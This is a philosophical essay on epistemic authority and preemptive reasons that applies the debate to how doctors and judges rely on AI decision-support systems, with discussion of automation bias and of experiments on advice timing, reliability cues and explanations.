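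Which side is right depends on whether the authority has already used the layperson's evidence. When their errors are independent, the layperson's opinion contains information that the authority's does not. If the authority had already made the best use of everything the layperson knew, he would be right 90% of the time whether or not she agreed with him. They would then disagree on 25 questions instead of 34, and she would be right on only two or three of the 25.

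### When a judgement screens off evidence

This condition can be written exactly. Let $p$ be the claim in question, $J$ the authority's judgement and $E$ a piece of the layperson's evidence. Once the layperson knows $J$, $E$ adds nothing if

$$P(p \mid J, E) = P(p \mid J)$$

In that case $J$ screens off $E$.

For example, two small birds, the willow warbler and the chiffchaff, look almost identical. A beginner sends a photograph of one to an expert, who says it is probably a willow warbler. Suppose that 90 of every 100 birds she calls probable willow warblers are willow warblers. The beginner notices that the bird has dark legs, which are more common in chiffchaffs. But the expert saw the legs too and thought other features mattered more. If she weighed everything properly, the dark-legged birds among the 100 are willow warblers as often as the rest, so the beginner should still be 90% confident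 that this bird is a willow warbler.

The beginner also heard the bird sing, and it sounded to him like a chiffchaff. Suppose he would think this of nine in ten chiffchaffs and one in ten willow warblers. Of the 100 birds, nine willow warblers and nine chiffchaffs would sound to him like chiffchaffs, so his confidence that the bird is a willow warbler should fall from 90% to 50%. It should fall even though the expert is much better at identifying birds, because she never heard the song. If he told her about it and she took it into account properly, her new judgement would screen off the song as well.

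Popowicz makes a similar point about patients, who know from experience what their symptoms are like and may have evidence that the doctor lacks. The doctor's judgement cannot screen off a symptom that the patient hasn't mentioned.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann builds this limit into his version of preemption. An expert's judgement replaces the layperson's evidence only if the layperson has no reason to believe that they have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside her field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. Grundmann thinks laypeople typically have no such reasons and know that they don't.

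The second half of that claim is doubtful. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor climbed into his plane without answering, and Bocheński followed him. Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind the original plan. Laypeople are often in that position when experts don't explain themselves.

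Preemption may also seem mysterious, because good evidence does not usually stop counting. In *Epistemic Authority*, a short conference abstract, Constantin and Grundmann explain it as a case of undercutting defeat, which is familiar from other settings. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's evidence does not properly support a belief. If a widget looks red and a colleague says it is under a red light, its appearance stops being a reason to think it is red. Similarly, an authority's belief gives the layperson a reason to think that someone better at the task has already evaluated the same evidence, so the layperson should stop relying on their own evaluation. Constantin and Grundmann later called this source-sensitive defeat, because it affects reliance on a particular source.

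Raz's exclusionary reasons concern what people act on, and McMyler finds it hard to see what the equivalent for beliefs would be. Preemption doesn't need such an equivalent if it is a form of undercutting defeat.

Constantin and Grundmann allow for cases in which a layperson can check an authority's claim. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. They say the layperson can rely on this observation, because a question is no longer within the astronomer's expertise once someone has a method at least as good as hers. Jäger objects that the same would be true if the layperson saw the comet, so the astronomer would lose her authority even though her prediction was right. This result is odd but does little harm, because she would lose authority only on whether the comet is visible tonight and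 would still be the person to ask about when it will return.

### Recognising a bad authority

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption deprives people of the means to notice when an authority has gone wrong. Suppose a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills. The patient should obviously refuse, but if the doctor's judgement replaces all of the patient's own reasons about medicine, it is unclear what grounds the patient would have for refusing.

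Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement can show that the doctor is no longer an authority, in which case the patient's own reasons count again. Grundmann defends preemption but rejects this reply because, if the patient's medical reasons have no weight, she can't use them to discredit the doctor.

His own answer is that preemption covers only reasons within the expert's field. The patient can still notice that other doctors disagree, that the doctor has contradicted herself, or that her claim conflicts with another science. Patients also keep their authority over their own experience, so a doctor with a brain scan cannot overrule someone who feels terrible pain.

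Where none of this helps, Grundmann accepts that the layperson should believe the expert, because outrageous claims can be true. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator is lengthened by 12 metres and lifted evenly, most people expect almost no gap, but it will hang 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. A person who rejected every surprising answer would wrongly reject this one.

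Grundmann compares a sense of outrage with seeing red under a red light. Even a strong impression of red is not evidence that the colleague was wrong about the light. The comparison is weaker for a doctor who prescribes thousands of pills. A shocking statement is stronger evidence of a mistake when competent experts rarely shock laypeople. Physicists regularly do, so a strange claim about time is little evidence of an error. Doctors almost never prescribe thousands of pills, so one who does is probably confused or joking. A patient can conclude this from knowing what doctors usually prescribe, without having her own opinion about the right dose.

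Lackey's objection is harder to answer when the person deferring grew up among bad authorities. A person raised by white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and so pass Zagzebski's tests for deferring to them. The other people they ask will agree with the leaders. Jäger points out that such leaders are not authorities if an authority must actually be better placed to get the truth. He concedes that this does not help people who choose the wrong authorities.

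Real experts can also abuse people's trust. Jäger's example is Larry Nassar, the USA Gymnastics doctor who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. A patient who let such a doctor decide what counted as treatment would have had to discount her own sense that something was wrong. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* responds to this kind of case with a narrower preemption thesis, under which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases.

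### Understanding and one's own reasons

A good authority may want people to think for themselves. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2015) proposes a "Socratic approach", in which authorities help people see how much their own reasons matter and how those reasons fit together. A mathematics teacher, for instance, wants pupils to see where their working went wrong, rather than replace it with the answer at the back of the book.

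As Popowicz reports, Zagzebski distinguishes the good of having more true beliefs and fewer false ones from the good of having beliefs that reflect all of one's reasons. If people can't have both, she thinks they should prefer the truth. They can sometimes have both, because even Raz allowed people to think about reasons they do not act on. A medical student can let a consultant's diagnosis decide how to treat a patient and still work out her own diagnosis to compare with it. Jäger's objection is strongest against a student who stops making this comparison, since she will one day have to diagnose patients alone.

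Katherine Dormandy raises a different problem, about which reasons a belief rests on. Suppose a layperson believes something for a good reason and then learns that an authority agrees. Preemption would require the layperson to stop basing the belief on the good reason and base it only on the authority's agreement. This looks like a step backwards. Jäger sets out Dormandy's argument that the two reasons together give better support than the authority's belief alone. If $a$ is the fact that the authority believes $p$, and $r$ is the layperson's own reason, then

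$$P(p \mid a, r) > P(p \mid a)$$

This inequality cannot hold if the authority's belief screens off $r$. Dormandy assumes that $a$ and $r$ are consistent and logically independent, and that neither lowers the other's probability, but these conditions do not guarantee the inequality. Suppose the bird in the photograph has pale legs, which suggest a willow warbler, and the expert says that it is one. All of Dormandy's conditions hold, but if the expert has already taken the legs into account, they add nothing to what she says. If the beginner also heard a willow warbler's song and the expert did not, the inequality does hold. Dormandy is therefore right about reasons that the authority never considered.

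Defenders of preemption say that a beginner who adds the bird's pale legs to the expert's opinion is counting the legs twice. Jäger replies that "the bird has pale legs" and "the expert thinks it is a willow warbler partly because of its pale legs" are different reasons, and sees no obstacle to using both. But the difference between them doesn't show that the first adds any support to the second. The expert's agreement does give the beginner some evidence that he is good at judging birds by their legs, which may help him with the next bird.

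Jäger and others also doubt that people can keep a good reason in mind without letting it influence their beliefs. Illusions suggest that they sometimes can. Two lines in a drawing may still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length.

### Exclusion or weight

Moore objects to Raz's starting point, arguing that moral prohibitions do not exclude other reasons. In his view, good consequences always count in favour of an act, but the badness of breaking a serious prohibition almost always outweighs them, so they seem not to count. He thinks that morality would require torturing an innocent child to death if that were the only way to save all of humanity. That would make little sense if the consequences had not counted all along.

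A defender of Raz can reply that exclusion has limits, and that a prohibition may exclude ordinary benefits from consideration but not the survival of humanity. But then the two accounts recommend the same acts, and it is hard to see what exclusion adds. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that it adds nothing to deliberation. One of Raz's examples is Ann, who has until midnight to accept a complicated investment and is too tired to trust her judgement. She turns it down because she has a reason not to act on her view of its merits, not because she thinks it is a bad investment. Himma replies that the balance of ordinary reasons can explain her decision just as well. For instance, the risk of making an expensive mistake when tired is an ordinary reason to decline.

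Moore treats expert advice differently from moral prohibitions. A forecast of rain changes what people should believe about whether they will get wet, but not what is good or bad about picnics. Moore accepts that it can then be rational not to reopen the question, and is willing to call this an exclusionary reason in a "heuristic" sense. His argument that exclusion is only a matter of weight therefore does not directly apply to beliefs based on what an expert says.

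Excluding a reason and outweighing it can also give different results for beliefs. Grundmann points out that however many people look at the widget and see red, their impressions never outweigh the warning about the red light. Enough of them eventually would if the warning only outweighed the widget's appearance instead of excluding it as a reason. He accepts that defeat can be partial when the evidence that someone is an expert is weak, so that a layperson's own reasons keep some of their weight. When the evidence is strong, it makes no difference how many beginners point out that the bird in the photograph has dark legs, though one clear recording of its song could change the expert's mind.

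## Whether preemption explains reliance on decision support

The idea of a preemptive reason might describe what doctors and judges do, if they let a recommendation replace their own reasons. It might also justify their doing so, if some systems are reliable enough on a given matter. Either claim could be true without the other. A doctor might set her evidence aside for software that is not reliable enough to justify this, or keep weighing her evidence when the software is reliable enough.

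### Can a decision-support system be an authority?

As Bell (2026) explains in a master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems are epistemic authorities. Authorities are usually defined as people with superior knowledge or ability who pass on information by telling others things. Software probably has no beliefs or intentions, so it cannot tell anyone anything in the full sense, yet people defer to it much as they defer to experts. Hauswald concludes that the usual definition is too narrow, and instead defines an authority as anything that gives signs of the truth strong enough that a person should believe what those signs suggest.

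Bell objects that the rings of a tree would then be an authority on its age, which reduces authority to reliability. Calling the rings an authority may well be a misuse of the word, but the track-record argument for deferring requires only reliability. For example, someone who has counted the rings of a felled oak should stop relying on a guess based on the width of its trunk.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot have expertise, however accurate they are, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities it requires. They do allow that a person who uses a system successfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a summary by the University of Zurich's bioethics institute (IBME), is less categorical and says that AI can hold "weak authority in certain contexts".

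The hybrid agent, made up of a doctor and her software, is more useful to a patient than to the doctor. The patient can defer to the two together, but the doctor still has to decide what to do when the software's output conflicts with her examination.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Accountability gives human experts a reason to be careful, so it is some evidence of reliability when nobody knows their track record, but it adds much less when the record is known. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the more modest claim that AI need not be an expert to be a potential source of authority. That claim seems better, because the case for deferring to a system rests on how often it is right,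 not on whether it understands medicine.

A system can also be an authority for some users and not others. The algorithm in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study might be an authority for many of the bail judges who did worse when they overrode it, but hardly for the 10% who did better.

### Deferring by default

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may be authorities and asks how people should respond to them. He uses "AI Preemptionism" for the view that such a system's output "replaces, rather than merely adds to" the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The view is attractive because of the track-record argument, which looks stronger for software that never gets tired and has no financial interest in the answer than for human experts.

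Lange rejects the view because he thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for machines. A user who is impressed by a system's record may assume that it has taken her reasons into account. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself when a question is beyond her competence, but a system gives no such sign. And a doctor who adopts an unexplained output gives up her own reasons without getting new ones.

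These objections apply to some systems much more than others. A neural network that labels a nodule "benign" gives no reasons, but a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report lists the nine facts behind its scores. A language model gives plenty of reasons, though they may not be what produced its answer. Many systems also report a probability, which indicates doubt when it is close to 50%.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the output is a "contributory" reason that the user combines with her own. He turns this into a rule for deciding whether to believe a claim. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

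- the question lies outside the domain in which developers have validated the system
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Otherwise, the user defers.

That last step makes the rule hard to distinguish from preemption with exceptions. Grundmann, who defends preemption, already makes exceptions for evidence the expert lacks and for reasons from outside the expert's field. When no exception applies, both philosophers tell the user to adopt the authority's answer regardless of the user's own view of the case.

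Suppose software with an excellent record of finding broken ribs labels an X-ray normal, but the doctor sees an obvious break. The X-ray is of the usual kind, the software has no history of such errors, nobody else has read the image, and the break is in the pixels that the software analysed. Unless the doctor counts herself as a comparably reliable authority, none of the four conditions applies, so Lange's rule requires her to defer. His definition gives the better answer, because it requires her to give some weight to what she sees, and an obvious break deserves a lot of weight.

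Lange could reply that an obvious break is evidence that the software is unreliable. But if one apparent error is enough to suspend deference, then so is any disagreement in which the user feels sure, and the default would have little effect. The rule therefore either requires the doctor to ignore the break or is no longer a rule of deference.

One remaining difference is that only a total evidence view lets a doctor become more confident when she independently agrees with the software. Lange's rule does not capture this because it covers only whether to believe a claim or its denial.

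Both positions also face a tension that *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes for experts in general, between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something on its authority. A doctor who never reads X-rays herself cannot notice that the software has started to miss fractures. To know whether an exception applies, she has to do some of the work that deferring would have saved her.

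### Which reasons a score can replace

On Raz's account, a directive replaces only the reasons it is supposed to reflect, so a PSA score can at most replace the judge's own opinion of what its nine inputs predict. A judge who feels that two missed hearings are a terrible sign could reasonably defer to the score on how bad they are. But the score cannot replace what she learns in the courtroom, because none of that went into it.

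Sometimes the courtroom evidence changes what the recorded facts mean. In the example of the stolen jacket, the defendant's time in hospital removes most of the reason for counting the missed hearings against him. The score already counts those hearings, so the judge has to reconsider whether they should count and guess what the score would have been without them.

A risk prediction that draws only on a patient's record cannot replace the evidence of a swollen calf that a doctor sees at the bedside. Image-reading software covers more of a radiologist's evidence because it analyses the same scan. If it were much better than her at reading scans, its output could replace her reading, though not what the patient told her about his symptoms.

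With a language model, the limit depends on what the clinician typed. Lange suggests that a user who has a reason the AI may not have considered could prompt it for an updated assessment, which isn't possible with a fixed formula that has no input for that reason. Even then, the new answer can replace the clinician's reason only if the system is good at assessing that sort of evidence.

Being an authority on a prediction also does not make a system an authority on how to act on it, such as whether to jail someone over a stolen jacket.

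### When clinicians and systems disagree

Preemption matters most when a professional and a system disagree, because deferring doesn't change the decision when they agree. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise three general policies for clinicians: deferring to the system, overruling it, and asking for a second opinion.

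They test the policies on a hypothetical 75-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath. A scan shows a small clot in the lung. The patient also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An untreated clot can kill, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and clots this small may not always need treatment. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient without them, partly because the patient seems stable and is worried after a bad experience with these drugs.

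Pozzi and colleagues argue that if the doctor deferred to the system, she would neglect what she learned at the bedside. That is right, but the case is not a counterexample to preemption, because a careful preemptionist would not tell her to defer either. By stipulation, the system performs about as well as human clinicians, so it is not a substantially better judge, and it lacks some of the doctor's evidence.

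The overruling policy has support in law and professional guidance. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to override them, and the American Medical Association recommends much the same for most clinical uses. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules do not specify when a person should override a system. They also think simply overruling the system wastes useful information. In their example, the doctor might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had first proposed. But a compromise is not necessarily safer, because even a short course carries some risk of bleeding.

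The second-opinion policy is Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", which, as Pozzi and colleagues describe it, requires a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with an AI system's to consult another physician. Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and an AI system cannot do on equal terms. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot may not have time for a second consultation, and that the other doctor may suggest yet another treatment.

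They also point out that the rule treats agreement as unproblematic, although a doctor and a system can both be wrong. How much this matters depends on how often the two make the same mistake. If the system had the authority's track record from the earlier example, the doctor had the layperson's, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 3 cases in 100. But if the doctor sees the system's answer first and tends to adopt it, the two will disagree less often and share more errors. A doctor who treats the output as preemptive would never trigger the rule.

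Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure can handle every disagreement, because disagreements have different sources. The doctor and the system may have different evidence, give the same evidence different weight, or reflect different views of which risks are acceptable. They prefer to abandon the idea of epistemic authority here because, under the definition they use, accepting an authority means disregarding other evidence. That goes too far for narrow tasks such as finding signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs, which they treat as an exception.

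### How well preemption matches behaviour

Whether professionals treat recommendations as preemptive is a separate, empirical question. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) reports a user study of how people attribute authority to AI, in which trust in automation was a primary factor. But people can regard a system as an authority and still not follow it, so how they make decisions is better evidence.

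Strong automation bias looks like preemption without its justification. The radiologist who follows the software despite a nodule's spiky edges doesn't let his own reasons affect his decision. Deferring could be right if the software were much better at such cases and had taken the edges and the patient's smoking into account, but it is a bias if he lacks good grounds for believing this.

The closest experimental match is Klingbeil and colleagues' game, in which many people followed an AI's advice to cooperate even though they expected the other player to refuse. If the advice affected only those who would otherwise have refused, about 40% of them cooperated because of it. Some may have let the advice replace their own judgement, while others may have weighed it against their judgement and decided that the AI had probably noticed something they had missed.

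Preemption explains weak automation bias less well, because a person who never looks at the contrary evidence has no reason of their own for the output to replace. Hatzistavrou's revision of Raz narrows this gap. On his account, a legitimate directive also excludes reweighing the reasons with a willingness to act on the result. He compares this with sticking to a decision, which Raz described as refusing to keep looking for more information and arguments. A pharmacist who does not reopen a question that reliable software has settled could be doing something similar.

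However, Hatzistavrou treats this only as the default and allows several kinds of reasoning to continue. A colonel whose general has ordered weekly training in a forest may still ask whether a severe storm cancels the exercise, or whether the order applies now that the forest has burned down. A doctor's equivalent question is whether an alert applies to this patient. Under any theory of authority she still has to ask it, and she cannot answer it without opening the chart.

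People who fail to check a system's advice may not regard the system as an authority. Skitka's students underrated their automated aid and still relied on it too much. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, many students followed wrong alerts even though the drug reference was the authority. A wish to save effort explains these results at least as well as preemption does.

Following a recommendation out of fear resembles Raz's original account more than the version about beliefs. The builder who pays a refund he thinks is too high acts against his own opinion without giving it up, and so does a judge who jails a defendant she expects to return to court. But the builder pays because the arbitrator had the right to decide, while the judge has weighed the risk of bad publicity along with her other reasons, so she would release the defendant if that risk disappeared.

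Much of the observed behaviour does not look like preemption. Seeing the PSA reduced the Dane County judge's disagreements with it by less than a fifth, and clinicians in Kenya ignored many good recommendations. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's figure an average weight of 0.44. Some of those cases could still involve preemption, because the average would be about the same if the pathologists adopted the AI's figure completely in 44% of cases and ignored it in the rest.

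### A test

Counting how often people move all the way to the advice would not show how many treat it as preemptive, because a person who weighs the evidence well may also move almost all the way. If a system's typical error is a third of the doctor's, and their errors are independent and not skewed in either direction, the best weight for its estimate is 0.9. A doctor who starts at 30% and sees advice of 70% should then end at 66%, which she will report as 70% if she rounds to the nearest ten. Someone who had no real opinion, or who wanted to finish quickly, would also answer 70%.

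A better test is to change the strength of the person's contrary evidence and keep the recommendation the same. Let $C$ mean that a patient has a clot, $S$ the system's output and $E$ what the doctor finds when she examines the patient. By the rules of probability,

$$\frac{P(C \mid S, E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S, E)} = \frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S, C)}{P(E \mid S, \text{not } C)}$$

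The last fraction is the strength of the finding. It is how common the finding is among patients with a clot, divided by how common it is among patients with the same score but no clot. A doctor who weighs her evidence uses the whole formula, while one who treats the score as preemptive leaves out this fraction.

Suppose the system estimates the risk at 10%. The doctor's estimate should depend on the finding as follows. The last column describes a doctor who ignores her own evidence until it is so strong that she decides something must be missing from the score, and only then starts to weigh it.

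| Strength of the finding | Weighing | Preemption | Preemption with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 27 | 75% | 10% | 75% |

Weighing produces a gradual rise in doctors' risk estimates, preemption produces a flat line, and preemption with an exception produces a sudden jump. Researchers would have to ask for the estimates, because decisions can hide the pattern. If the doctors order a scan whenever they put the risk above 40%, those in the "weighing" and "exception" columns make identical decisions. Researchers would also need several cases from each doctor, because if every doctor's estimate jumped, but at different points, the group's average would still rise gradually.

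The result also depends on whether the system has used the evidence. If it has used a finding properly, the score screens that finding off, so the last fraction equals 1 however alarming the finding looks. A doctor who weighs the evidence well should then ignore the finding, just as a doctor who treats the score as preemptive would. The informative comparison is therefore between evidence the system used and evidence it lacked.

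| How the doctor treats the score | Effect of stronger evidence that the system used well | Effect of stronger evidence that the system lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs it well | None | Gradual |
| Lets it replace only the reasons it reflects | None | Gradual |
| Lets it replace all her reasons | None | None |
| Counts evidence twice | Gradual | Gradual |

This test could not distinguish a doctor who weighs the evidence well from one who follows a careful version of preemption, because both would give the same estimates. It would identify people who let a score replace evidence that the score never included, which neither side in the philosophical debate defends. The researchers would have to check that participants had taken in the contrary evidence, for instance by asking them to report it, because the estimates of someone who never looked at it would also stay the same. If fear of blame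 affected participants' decisions, their estimates would rise with the evidence but their decisions would lag behind.

None of the experiments with clinicians tests this directly, because none varied the strength of contrary evidence while keeping the recommendation the same. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who had been more confident in their first estimates gave the AI less weight, as expected if they were weighing its advice against their own judgment. But confident experts may also differ from the others in skill or stubbornness. Skitka's experiment with an imaginary aeroplane came closer to a direct test. Students mostly chose the source they knew to be more reliable, but this is consistent with both accounts, because under preemption a computer less reliable than the gauges is not an authority.

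### What preemption adds to the psychology

Psychologists usually explain strong automation bias as overtrust, in which a person gives a system too much weight. In preemption, the person gives their own evidence no weight. Suppose a doctor overtrusts the software and treats its 10% risk estimate as if it were 2%. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 27 would still raise her estimate to about 36%. A second doctor, who treats the score as preemptive, might understand its accuracy perfectly and stay at 10%. Telling people how accurate a system is could correct the overtrust, but the second doctor needs to know what the score left out.

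Preemption does not explain why some sources have this effect and others do not. Human experts are the standard example of an epistemic authority, yet in Klingbeil and colleagues' game, only the "AI" advice had a significant effect. If people defer because they think a system is the better judge, those who rate it more highly should follow it more. This was roughly true of the workers in Beck and colleagues' study, but not of the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

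Omission errors are even harder to explain by preemption. When prescribing software displays no warning, it gives the doctor no directive or opinion. The missing warning could work as a preemptive reason only if she takes it to mean that the software has checked the drug and found it safe. Some doctors may believe that, but others may not have thought about whether the drug was safe, because nothing on the screen prompted them to.

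## Ways of keeping professional judgement independent

Requiring doctors to record their own view before they see a system's output can stop them from treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Recording a first judgement belongs to the first group, and accuracy figures and explanations belong to the second. Neither kind helps a judge who already disagrees with a score but is afraid to say so.

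### Judging before seeing the advice

Making a judgement before seeing the system's output forces the person to look at the case, which should prevent the weak form of automation bias. It also keeps the system's number from anchoring their first estimate, but it can't stop them from abandoning that estimate once they see the number.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 members of the public in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with seven witness statements, all pointing to guilt or all to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants gave their own judgement, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. The other half saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then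 gave their own judgement with the rating hidden.

| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, rating not on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The participants who got 66.2% in the top row had not yet seen the wrong rating, so the row shows that wrong advice does harm, not that judging first protects against it. Any protection would have to appear in the final decisions, where participants who judged first ended at 43.2% and the others at 36.8%. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

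Few people adopted the AI's wrong rating (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the other 76). Most of the errors were ratings of "medium", which neither the AI nor the witnesses had given. A study that counted only how often people followed wrong recommendations would have missed nearly all of this harm.

In a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer witness statements, judging before seeing the AI's rating again gave no protection against its errors. After confirming or changing their judgement, 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the rating was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI first. Results for lay people conflict, however. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca's group on choosing healthier meals, in which people who judged first did better when the advice was wrong and followed it less.

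Xu, Hu and colleagues provide some evidence from professionals in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions either before or after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Both groups answered twice to keep their effort equal. When the suggestion was wrong, seeing it first led to worse results, both for the physicians and for 623 lay people who did a simpler task. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports a suggestion that software should require users to commit to a hypothesis before it shows its output.

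Requiring people to judge before they see the AI's advice could waste good advice. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw the AI first gave correct judgements in both cases where it was right, compared with 35.1% of those who had to judge without it. The second experiment found no such difference. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, and helped very little afterwards. But some people evidently do change an answer they have committed to. The physicians who watched the video of a heart patient answered before they saw GPT-4's advice, and their scores still rose by 17 or 18 points.

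Making a judgement before seeing the tool's rating also doesn't reduce the effort of disagreeing with it. Agudo and colleagues modelled their screens on RisCanvi, a tool that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating with one button to confirm it and another to modify it, and a second person must approve any modification. They disagree with the tool 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove over-reliance, since most ratings may be low and correct. Still, an official who had written down a different rating beforehand would need the same approval to modify the tool's rating.

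Agudo and colleagues would prefer the human to decide first, the AI to check that decision for mistakes, and another person or a committee to settle any conflict. This would at least guarantee that someone examines the case without seeing the AI's answer, but it would be expensive in a bail court that hears dozens of cases a day.

### Signals of reliability

A system could flag the few recommendations that are likely to be wrong. A doctor doesn't have time to check every recommendation thoroughly, but she could concentrate on the flagged ones.

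Qazi and colleagues tested this in their second trial, with 72 physicians who had already been trained to use language models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light for each recommendation.

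According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

Physicians who received the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is useful if it's real, but the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The trial also can't show which cue was responsible for any gain, because the same physicians received both.

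It is unclear from the 7.6 points whether the physicians also rejected more correct advice. The colour scheme may have encouraged this. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models rate one of its answers at 88%. If that rating is accurate, the answer will be correct almost nine times in ten, yet it gets a red light. A physician who takes red to mean "wrong" would reject many correct diagnoses. Comparing the two groups on the three cases with correct advice would show whether this happened.

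Generalising from planted errors is also a problem because other models had a good chance of spotting mistakes that the researchers had put into the text. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, similar models may well make the same one and rate it highly. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. In a hospital, the errors that such raters approve could be the most dangerous ones.

The cues also don't necessarily make a physician's judgement more independent. A physician who ignores a recommendation only because the light is red has deferred to the cue instead of the recommendation. If the red light prompts her to go back to the patient's test results, she is assessing the evidence herself. Both responses count as successes in the score if the diagnosis is right.

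### Explanations

An explanation gives people something to check. If software classifies a mole as cancerous and gives its irregular border as the reason, a doctor can look at the border. But a fluent explanation may convince people who haven't checked it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, and that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

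Xu and colleagues asked lay participants to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if its prediction came with a language model's explanation and by 8.6 points if it didn't. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation given was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, but a lay person doesn't know how much of it should cause concern.

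The physicians had a harder task, which was to name the disease themselves. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 17.7% with language-model explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

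Accounts of the study differ slightly on how well the physicians resisted wrong advice. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that the effect of persuasive explanations fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. The result is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because the physicians' top diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left very few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn.

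Spitzer and colleagues' experiment is more informative here, because its participants were specialists who could do the task. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats gave no statistically significant improvement.

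| Format of the advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five, judged by the top entry | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges are there because Spitzer and colleagues separated advice with a correct explanation from advice with an incorrect one.)

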